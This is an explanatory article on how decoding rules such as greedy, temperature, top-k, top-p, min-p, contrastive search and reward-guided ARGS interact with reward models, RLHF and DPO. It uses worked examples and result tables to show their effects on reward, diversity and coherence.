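# Reward, diversity and coherence in aligned text generation, and how decoding choices change them

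## How does a language model choose its words, and how are the results scored?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back to the model, and repeats. Two chatbots that run on the same model can therefore behave differently if their decoding rules differ, and one may give the same answer to a question every time while the other gives a new answer on each request.

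People who build or study language models usually want at least three things from the output: readers should like it, it should not repeat itself, and it should be coherent and stick to the prompt. Researchers have a score for each. A decoding rule that raises one score may well lower another, so the choice of rule matters and no rule is obviously best.

### From probabilities to a token

For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the model's probability for the whole response is a product of next-token probabilities:

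$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

To get each factor, the model first computes a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context.

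Suppose the text so far is "He put the kettle on the" and the vocabulary has only five tokens, to keep the arithmetic simple. The invented probabilities are 50% for "stove", 25% for "counter", 16% for "hob", 6% for "floor" and 3% for "moon".

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, $\arg\max_v P(v)$, which here is "stove". It involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same response each time. Because it considers only the next token, it can miss a more probable sentence that starts with a less probable token. Beam search, long the standard method in machine translation, looks for the most probable sentence by extending several partial responses in parallel.

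Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a random point on a line one unit long, divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length equal to its token's probability. If "stove" has a probability of one half, its piece covers half the line, so the dart lands on a different token half the time.

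Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. It divides every logit by a number $T$:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} \;\propto\; P(v)^{1/T}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding. At $T = 0.5$ the chance of "stove" rises to 73%, while at $T = 2$ it falls to 35% and the chance of "moon" nearly triples. At any temperature above zero, "moon" can still be chosen.

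If every step carried a 3% risk of a token like "moon", a response of 25 tokens would have a better than even chance of containing at least one, and at 500 tokens, by Aboulalaâ's calculation, it would be practically certain. Each such token also affects the probabilities of all later tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Plain sampling produced talking cattle who said things like "Lunch, marge". Beam search, at the opposite extreme, produced a fluent opening and then repeated the name of a Mexican university. The researchers attributed the incoherence of plain sampling to what they called the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have a substantial probability of being chosen.

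Truncation cuts off that tail. It keeps a set $S$ of tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S, \qquad P'(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The truncation rules in common use differ only in how they define $S$. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single $k$ suits every position in a text: where hundreds of words would do, a small $k$ throws away good ones, and where only one or two would do, a large $k$ lets in bad ones and, through the rescaling, makes them more likely than before. Their own proposal, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$:

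$$\sum_{v \in S} P(v) \ge p$$

The set then grows where the distribution is flat and shrinks where it is peaked.

Min-p ties the cutoff to the leading token instead. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it by a base threshold $p_{\text{base}}$, which they suggest setting between 0.05 and 0.1:

$$S = \{\, v : P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_u P(u) \,\}$$

With a base of 0.1, a token remains a candidate if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token. In the kettle example, the most probable token has a probability of 50%, so the cutoff is 5%, which keeps "floor" and excludes "moon".

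The table shows the probability of each of the five tokens under each rule, as a rounded percentage. The temperature is 1 except in the two temperature columns.

| Token | Plain sampling | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, base 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 50 | 100 | 73.0 | 34.9 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| counter | 25 | 0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 25.8 |
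| hob | 16 | 0 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 0 | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| floor | 6 | 0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| moon | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature and truncation can be combined, usually with temperature applied first. Whether top-p or min-p is then stricter depends on the shape of the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The probability of "light" is 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p lets through "water", "a" and "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". In the kettle example, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the min-p cutoff to about 3.5%, so min-p no longer excludes "moon", now at 8.6%, while top-p at 0.9 still does.

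All of these rules except beam search have a common form. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, treat decoding as the choice of a distribution $q$ over tokens, from which the next token then comes:

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_v q(v)\, z_v \;-\; \lambda \sum_v q(v) \log q(v)$$

The first term rewards putting probability on tokens with high logits, and the second rewards spreading it out. With $\lambda = 0$, all the probability goes to the top token, which is greedy decoding. With $\lambda > 0$, the solution is exactly the softmax at temperature $\lambda$. Top-k, top-p and min-p add a hard constraint that $q$ puts no weight outside a set $S$, which each method chooses differently.

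*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrastive search, which also involves no randomness. The method considers the $k$ most probable tokens and selects the one that best balances high probability against low similarity to the tokens already in the text. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the tokens. A weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and at $\alpha = 0$ the method is the same as greedy decoding.

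Aboulalaâ reports that chat systems in 2026 normally sample with a temperature and top-p, and that several leading models now accept only their default sampling settings.

### Reward models and preference training

A decoding rule can only use the probabilities the model produces, and a model that has only been trained on a large collection of documents produces probabilities suited to continuing documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model at this stage of training. Given an unfinished sentence that called for the name of the US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then went on to write about an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Further training teaches such a model to answer questions.

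The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$.

The next step needs a different kind of data, pairs of responses to the same prompt with a record of which one a person preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline, while the other says to "just say you were busy". Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Lambert explains that this model is commonly a language model with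 a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into the score.

The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which belongs to a family of formulas that researchers first used for choices between sensory stimuli and between means of transport. It assumes that a person sees each response's true reward $r$ plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better. With noise of a particular standard shape (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ is

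$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

and training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the model gives the polite reply a reward of 2 and the curt one a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people prefer the polite reply 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, so training pushes them toward the right order. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A reward of 6 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with other rewards from the same model.

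Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern of fine-tuning a model, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

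The exact solution of the RLHF problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The ideal aligned model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal aligned model gives the better one about 7.4 times the probability of the other.

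*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, solves that formula for the reward. The reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for both responses in a pair. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the shared term and lets one train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

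An aligned model is a language model that has been through some form of preference training. It still outputs next-token probabilities, so every decoding rule above still applies. But the training has made some responses more likely and others less likely before decoding begins.

### Three scores for the result

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used three scores to compare decoding rules. The ARGS method is a form of reward-guided decoding. At each step, it adds a weighted reward to the language model's score for each of the top candidate tokens. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered test prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Responses were at most 128 tokens long.

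The first score, average reward, is the mean of the reward model's numbers over the responses to all $N$ test prompts:

$$\text{average reward} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i)$$

The reward model came from the same collection and matched the human choice on about 75% of the pairs that the researchers held back for checking. Reward models are useful because people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a rule for a helpful answer. A reward model extends those judgements to thousands of responses at a time that no person has read.

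Diversity, the second score, counts repeated phrases. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and for one response $y$ the score is

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{total } n\text{-grams in } y}$$

With each word as a token, "I can help and I can help you" has seven 2-grams, of which five are different, six 3-grams, of which five are different, and five 4-grams, all different. The score is the product of these fractions, 5/7 × 5/6 × 5/5, or about 0.60. A response with no repeated pair of words scores 1, and one that keeps repeating the same words scores close to 0. This score measures within-response diversity. Across-response diversity, which is how much several responses to the same prompt differ from one another, needs other measures.

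Diversity within a response matters because language models often repeat themselves. In a greedy response printed by Khanov and colleagues, the assistant asks a person planning a Christmas light show three times how many strings of lights they want to connect. Diversity across responses matters when someone asks for ten story ideas, or requests another reply because the first was not useful.

The third score, coherence, compares the response with its prompt. A separate model called SimCSE turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $e_x$ and $e_y$:

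$$\text{coherence}(x, y) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\|e_x\| \, \|e_y\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Coherence matters because a fluent, varied and pleasant reply is useless if it answers a different question.

These measures of diversity and coherence come from Su and colleagues, who had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia articles. Greedy decoding scored 0.04 on diversity and top-p scored 0.94, close to the 0.95 of the human originals. On coherence, greedy decoding scored slightly higher than top-p, at 0.587 against 0.577, even though its text was full of loops. The human text scored 0.644.

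Adding the scores into one total would not help much, because the total depends on how each score is weighted. In the ARGS experiments, average rewards lay between about 3 and 7 on a scale without a fixed zero, while diversity and coherence cannot exceed 1. The right weights depend on the use. Someone checking the dose of a medicine has little use for variety, while a novelist looking for a plot may accept a few strange suggestions to get one good one. A better summary is the Pareto front, the group of settings at which no score can rise without another falling, which leaves the weighting to the user. The weighting matters here because no decoding rule in the ARGS comparison came first on all three scores.

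## Why does the decoding rule change the average reward?

A reward model gives an answer the same score whichever decoding rule produced it, so a new rule can change the average reward only by changing how often each answer appears. A small example shows that the average can rise or fall.

Suppose that a model has five possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
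| A | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 3 |
| E | 0.05 | −4 |

For simplicity, let each decoding rule act on whole answers, as if each answer were a single token. The expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by their probabilities. The effective number of answers, a measure of across-response diversity, is the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)\Big)$$

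It equals 5 when all five answers are equally likely and 1 when the same answer always appears.

| Decoding rule | Expected reward | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain sampling | 1.30 | 4.12 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.99 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1.58 | 3.60 |

Greedy decoding does worst because the most likely answer, A, is only the fourth best. Plain sampling reaches better answers but produces E one time in twenty, which lowers the average reward by 0.2 points. Top-p removes only E, so it has the highest reward and keeps most of the variety. Top-k with k = 2 also removes E, but it removes C and the best answer, D, as well.

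Truncation raises the average reward here because the least likely answer happens to have a very low reward. If D and E swapped rewards, top-p would remove the best answer and lower the average from 0.95 to 0.84. In general, removing a set of answers raises the expected reward exactly when their average reward is lower than that of the remaining answers.

### A rule for temperature

Temperature removes nothing, so its effect takes a little calculus. Let $q$ be the model's distribution over whole answers. Raise it to a power $a$, which is one divided by the temperature, and renormalise:

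$$q_a(y) = \frac{q(y)^a}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^a}$$

A larger $a$ means a sharper distribution. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{da}\log q_a(y) = \log q(y) - \mathbb{E}_{q_a}[\log q]$$

An answer gains probability if its log-probability is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by the reward and by $q_a(y)$, then summing over answers, yields

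$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_a}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q_a}\big(r, \log q\big)$$

In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove that lowering the temperature raises the expected reward when more likely answers tend to have higher rewards, and lowers it when they tend to have lower rewards.

The covariance is an average under $q_a$, so its sign can change as the temperature falls. In the five-answer example, it is about +0.21 at temperature 1 and −0.07 at temperature 0.5. The expected reward peaks at 1.35 near temperature 0.65, then falls towards 1.00, its value under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature helps at first mainly because it makes E rarer. Once E has almost gone, lowering it further mostly replaces B, C and D with A. If E had a reward of 1 instead of −4, the covariance at temperature 1 would be −0.19, and lowering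 the temperature would reduce the expected reward from the start.

Tomihari and Sato tested the rule with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 500 competition problems, with correctness as the reward. Plain sampling solved 50.8% of the problems, while sampling approximately from the whole-answer distribution with $a = 4$ solved 71.4%. The same procedure on a model with random weights also produced answers with higher probability under that model, but none of them was correct. They then constructed rewards with different correlations to the model's log-probability, some of them negative, and the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance.

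An average over a test set combines one such covariance per prompt, and the same $a$ does not move every prompt equally far. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that for $a$ near 1 the distance is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_a \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{(a-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\log q)$$

The same temperature may thus make sampling nearly deterministic for a prompt whose answers vary widely in probability but hardly affect another prompt. Yang and colleagues also found a case where a higher average was misleading. With $a = 4$, the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined most closely, the total probability of correct answers rose, but the probability of the leading wrong answer rose more.

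### Why token-by-token temperature is only an approximation

No chatbot applies temperature to whole answers in the way the formula requires, because the sum in the denominator would run over every possible text. Decoders apply it to one token at a time. The probability of an answer then becomes

$$q^{\text{token}}_a(y) = \frac{q(y)^a}{\prod_j Z_j(y_{<j})}, \qquad Z_j(y_{<j}) = \sum_v q(v \mid y_{<j})^a$$

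where $y_{<j}$ is the text before token $j$. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out in a short proof, each $Z_j$ depends on the text so far. The denominator therefore differs between answers, whereas the whole-answer formula divides all of them by the same number.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use two-token answers to show how applying temperature to whole answers differs from applying it to tokens. In a version of their example with probabilities that add up to 1, the likeliest answer begins with "a" and has a probability of 44%, while two others begin with "b" and have 28% each. With $a = 2$, temperature on whole answers squares 44, 28 and 28 separately, which raises the chance of "a" to 55%. Temperature on tokens first adds the two "b" answers together and then squares 44 and 56, which lowers the chance of "a" to 38%.

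Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the discrepancy. Relative to token-level temperature, whole-answer temperature multiplies the odds of token "a" against token "b" by

$$\exp\big((a-1)\,(H_b - H_a)\big)$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Rényi entropies, of order $a$, of the text that could follow each token. Rényi entropy is a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to likely outcomes. Here $H_a$ is zero, since only one continuation exists, $H_b$ is $\log 2$, and the factor is 2. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adds that the two procedures coincide on the last token, which has no future to take into account.

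The covariance rule survives in a modified form. For token-level temperature, the same differentiation gives

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(r,\; \sum_j \big[\log q(y_j \mid y_{<j}) - \mu_j\big]\Big)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average log-probability of the next token at that point under the sharpened distribution. An answer gains from cooling if its tokens beat their immediate rivals, even when they lead to a place where every continuation is improbable. The difference from the whole-answer rule can be modest in practice. In the mathematics test, ordinary token-level temperature at 0.25 reached 68.3%, most of the way from 50.8% to 71.4%.

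Greedy decoding can also lower the average reward substantially, because choosing the most likely token at each step can produce a loop. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For Qwen2.5-Math, average accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, greedy decoding scored 12 to 18 points lower because it made the model repeat itself endlessly.

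### What preference training changes

Preference training alters the probabilities themselves, and so it alters the covariance. Since the ideal aligned model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, its log-probability is $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the covariance rule gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \log \pi^*) = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

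The last term cannot be negative, so lowering the temperature of an ideally aligned model raises the average reward unless the first term is negative enough to outweigh it. The first term is negative when answers that are likely under the reference model tend to have lower rewards than unlikely ones.

If the five answers come from the reference model and we align it with $\beta = 1$, D, the best answer, becomes the most likely at 34%, and E's probability falls to almost zero. The first term is −0.363 and the second is 0.568, so their sum is positive. The expected reward is now 2.08 for plain sampling, 2.26 for temperature 0.5, and 3.00 for greedy decoding, which was previously the worst rule. With $\beta = 4$, alignment is too weak to change the most likely answer from A, so greedy decoding still gets 1.00, against 1.61 for plain sampling. We therefore can't predict which rule will score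 highest just from knowing that a model is aligned.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same algebra to training. As the weight $1/\beta$ on the reward grows, the average of any property of the answers changes at a rate equal to that property's covariance with reward. This holds for an answer's log-probability under the reference model, so training makes answers less typical of the reference model only when that log-probability covaries negatively with reward.

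### Does a higher reward mean a lower probability?

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, argue that probability and quality generally trade off against each other across large collections of answers. They start from a standard result in information theory: a long series of random draws nearly always lands in the typical set, where the average log-probability is close to minus the entropy. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain this with a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less likely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is over 53%.

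For $N$ answers from the ideal aligned model, the average of $\log \pi^*$ therefore settles near $-H$, where $H$ is that model's entropy. Writing $\log \pi^*$ out as above turns this into

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_i r(y_i) \;\approx\; \log Z - H$$

Because the right-hand side is constant, a collection with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the reference model, and the relationship is linear. Tan and colleagues infer that a decoding rule selects a point on this line, and that a high temperature should raise the average reward because it produces less probable text.

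One experiment tested this with a reference model, a reward model and an aligned model, all based on Llama 2 7B. The aligned model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 sampling schemes, which combined truncation rules with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. For single answers, reward and reference log-probability had a positive rank correlation of 0.38. When the answers from each scheme were resampled into 2,000 large collections, the correlation between average reward and average log-probability was −0.93. Schemes with higher temperatures had higher average rewards, and at temperature 1 every truncation rule had a lower average reward than plain sampling.

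More probable answers tended to be better, but schemes that produced more probable answers tended to be worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds among individuals reverses among group averages. Both patterns can hold because the first mostly reflects differences among answers within a scheme, and the second reflects differences between schemes.

The measurement is striking, but the typical-set argument does not explain it. The proposition covers samples from the unmodified aligned model, whereas the experiment compares 25 modified ones. If the answers come from some other distribution $\tilde q$, the averages satisfy

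$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde q}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde q}[r] = \log Z + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde q}[\log \pi^*]$$

and the last term depends on the decoding rule. Under whole-answer temperature it rises with $a$ at a rate equal to the variance of $\log \pi^*$, so cooling shifts the whole line upwards and leaves room for reward and reference probability to rise together. Tan and colleagues do offer a bridge from the proposition to truncation. If alignment leaves unchanged which tokens survive the cut, truncating the aligned model is the same as aligning a truncated reference model. But the truncated reference model has its own $Z$ and $H$, so each rule gets its own line.

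The proposition also cannot produce the reversal within a single scheme. Averages of independent draws have the same correlation as the draws themselves, so a positive relationship among single answers would stay positive among random collections. The paper's experiment with artificial data gave a correlation of −0.92, but the researchers deliberately built collections spread evenly over ten bands of average log-probability and then looked at those in the typical set. This guaranteed a negative correlation, because it fixed the sum of two quantities while forcing one of them to vary.

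With the Llama models, each collection was 200,000 draws from only 2,000 answers, which leaves almost no variation within a scheme, so the 50,000 points behind the figure of −0.93 are effectively closer to 25. A second test, on a model trained with DPO, gave −0.97, but its reward was calculated by comparing the aligned and reference models' probabilities, so reference probability was part of both quantities being compared. The log-probabilities are also totals over all tokens, which fall as answers get longer, so length may account for part of the pattern.

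Even when reward and reference probability trade off, lowering the temperature could raise either one. In the five-answer model aligned with $\beta = 1$, it raises reward and lowers reference probability. As the temperature falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and then to greedy decoding, the expected reward rises from 1.94 to 2.08, 2.26 and 3.00, while the average reference log-probability falls from −1.61 to −1.65, −1.74 and −2.30.

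Other experiments did not find the direction of effect that Tan and colleagues reported. Khanov and colleagues found a higher reward for greedy decoding than for sampling in their ARGS comparison. *MA-RLHF* (2024) tested models trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on summaries of online posts and found no gain in reward from raising the temperature from 0 to 1. The ordinary PPO model's reward was stable at temperatures below 0.8 and declined above that, while the reward of a variant that treats groups of tokens as single actions was stable up to 1. Khanov and colleagues' model had learned from preferred answers by supervised fine-tuning alone, so its distribution need not have the ideal aligned form. This might explain the disagreement with Tan and colleagues, but the PPO results make that explanation less convincing.

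The kind of training does matter in at least one comparison. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that, as temperature increased, the average score on four sets of mathematics problems fell for a model trained to be more certain of its outputs but rose for models trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests that reinforcement learning moves good tokens up the ranking without always making them the most likely, so a low temperature still misses them. This hypothesis concerns accuracy and may not apply to a preference reward. Tan and colleagues and *MA-RLHF* differ in task, reward model, training and temperature range, any of which could change the sign of the covariance. A fair test would measure that covariance among answers to the same prompt, then change the temperature and check whether the reward changes as predicted.

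One sentence in Tan and colleagues' results also conflicts with their theory. They write that top-p at 0.95 gave a lower average reward than top-p at 0.90, and describe this as expected. But 0.90 cuts more of the tail, which should make the text more probable and, by their theory, lower its reward. They also found that every truncation rule scored below plain sampling, which suggests that 0.95 should score higher than 0.90 because it is closer to plain sampling. Their figure plots the results as clusters of points without stating the averages. Either the sentence swaps the two settings, or this pair is an exception to the predicted trade-off.

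### Decoding as optimisation

Ji and colleagues describe each decoding rule as maximising the model's own score plus a term for spread. Reward is not part of this objective, so a rule can be optimal by that standard and still favour answers that people dislike. This helps explain why we can't tell from theory alone whether a rule will raise or lower the average reward.

What the framework does determine is the shape of the distribution. Entropy has an infinitely steep slope at zero probability, so a rule that rewards entropy never quite excludes a token. Ji and colleagues show that replacing the entropy term with a penalty on squared probabilities leads to a rule called sparsemax:

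$$q(v) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\max\big(0,\; s(v) - \eta\big)$$

Here $s(v)$ is the token's score, $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty, and $\eta$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0 and $\lambda = 2$, the threshold is 1.5 and the probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0. Softmax at temperature 2 would give the third token 12%. Sparsemax can give low-scoring tokens zero probability without a separate truncation step.

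Ji and colleagues also use the framework to design a new rule, Best-of-K, for uses that draw several samples. It adds a bonus for tokens likely to appear at least once in $K$ draws and a penalty for moving away from the model's distribution. On the same 500 mathematics problems, at temperature 0.9, Best-of-K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to as much as 71.6%, while top-k reached 56.2%. At temperature 0.1, plain sampling already scored 72.2% and the best Best-of-K setting scored 74.2%, so most of the gain at 0.9 comes from recovering accuracy lost at the higher temperature.

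Preference training fits the same template once reward enters the score. The RLHF objective, for whole answers, is equal to

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + \beta H(q)$$

Applying temperature $T$ to the ideal aligned model only changes the weight on the entropy $H(q)$, from $\beta$ to $\beta T$. The weight on reference log-probability relative to reward stays at $\beta$, the value set in training. Even at zero temperature, the model chooses the answer with the highest $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Changing this relative weight after training requires a reward score during decoding, as in reward-guided decoding and best-of-N.

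## How do greedy, sampled and truncated decoding compare on all three scores?

Khanov and colleagues compared two versions of their reward-guided method, ARGS, with four ordinary decoding rules on the same prompts and published all three scores for each. This is an early result on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model that is small and weak by 2026 standards.

The HH-RLHF dataset has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for one pass on only the preferred responses. They then initialized a reward model from this fine-tuned model and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The reward model was 74.58% accurate on held-out pairs.

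### One step of ARGS

At each step, ARGS takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and runs the reward model on each of the $k$ extended texts. The score of a token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<j}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<j}, v)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the language model's output for that token and $w$ is the weight on the reward. ARGS-greedy picks the token with the highest score. ARGS-stochastic samples from the softmax of the scores at a temperature $\tau$. Logits and log-probabilities give the same choices, since they differ by the same constant for every token.

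Suppose the response so far is "I'm" and there are three candidates. With invented numbers, and with $w = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.7$, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward of extended text | Score | Chance under ARGS-stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 50% | −0.69 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 35% |
| happy | 30% | −1.20 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 60% |
| sure | 10% | −2.30 | 1.2 | −0.50 | 5% |

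Ordinary greedy decoding would continue with "not", while ARGS-greedy continues with "happy". Without the reward term, sampling from these three tokens at the same temperature would produce "happy" only 30% of the time. In general, token $b$ overtakes token $a$ when

$$w\,(r_b - r_a) > \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

so "happy" overtakes "not" once $w$ exceeds 0.85. At $w = 1.5$, one extra point of reward makes up for being about 4.5 times less probable.

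At $\tau = 1$, ARGS-stochastic samples the next token $v$ with probability proportional to $P(v)\,e^{wr}$. This is the formula for the ideal aligned model, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$, but ARGS applies it to one token at a time instead of to whole responses. It therefore scores unfinished responses with a reward model that was trained on complete ones.

The extra computation is $k$ runs of the reward model per token. With OPT-2.7b, an older Meta model, and $k = 10$, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

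### The ARGS results

For the main comparison, Khanov and colleagues used top-k with $k = 40$ at temperature 0.7, top-p with $p = 0.95$, and contrastive search with $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. ARGS used $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$, the settings that gave the highest average reward on validation data. The table shows the scores for the fine-tuned model and the original LLaMA-7B.

| Decoding rule | Reward, fine-tuned | Diversity, fine-tuned | Coherence, fine-tuned | Reward, original | Diversity, original | Coherence, original |
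|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 3.981 | 0.567 | 0.426 |
| Top-k | 5.476 | 0.783 | 0.551 | 3.757 | 0.679 | 0.463 |
| Top-p | 5.117 | 0.813 | 0.542 | 3.313 | 0.743 | 0.455 |
| Contrastive | 5.245 | 0.824 | 0.470 | 3.823 | 0.668 | 0.352 |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.872 | 0.670 | 0.526 | 5.026 | 0.611 | 0.456 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.558 | 0.772 | 0.525 | 4.787 | 0.700 | 0.463 |

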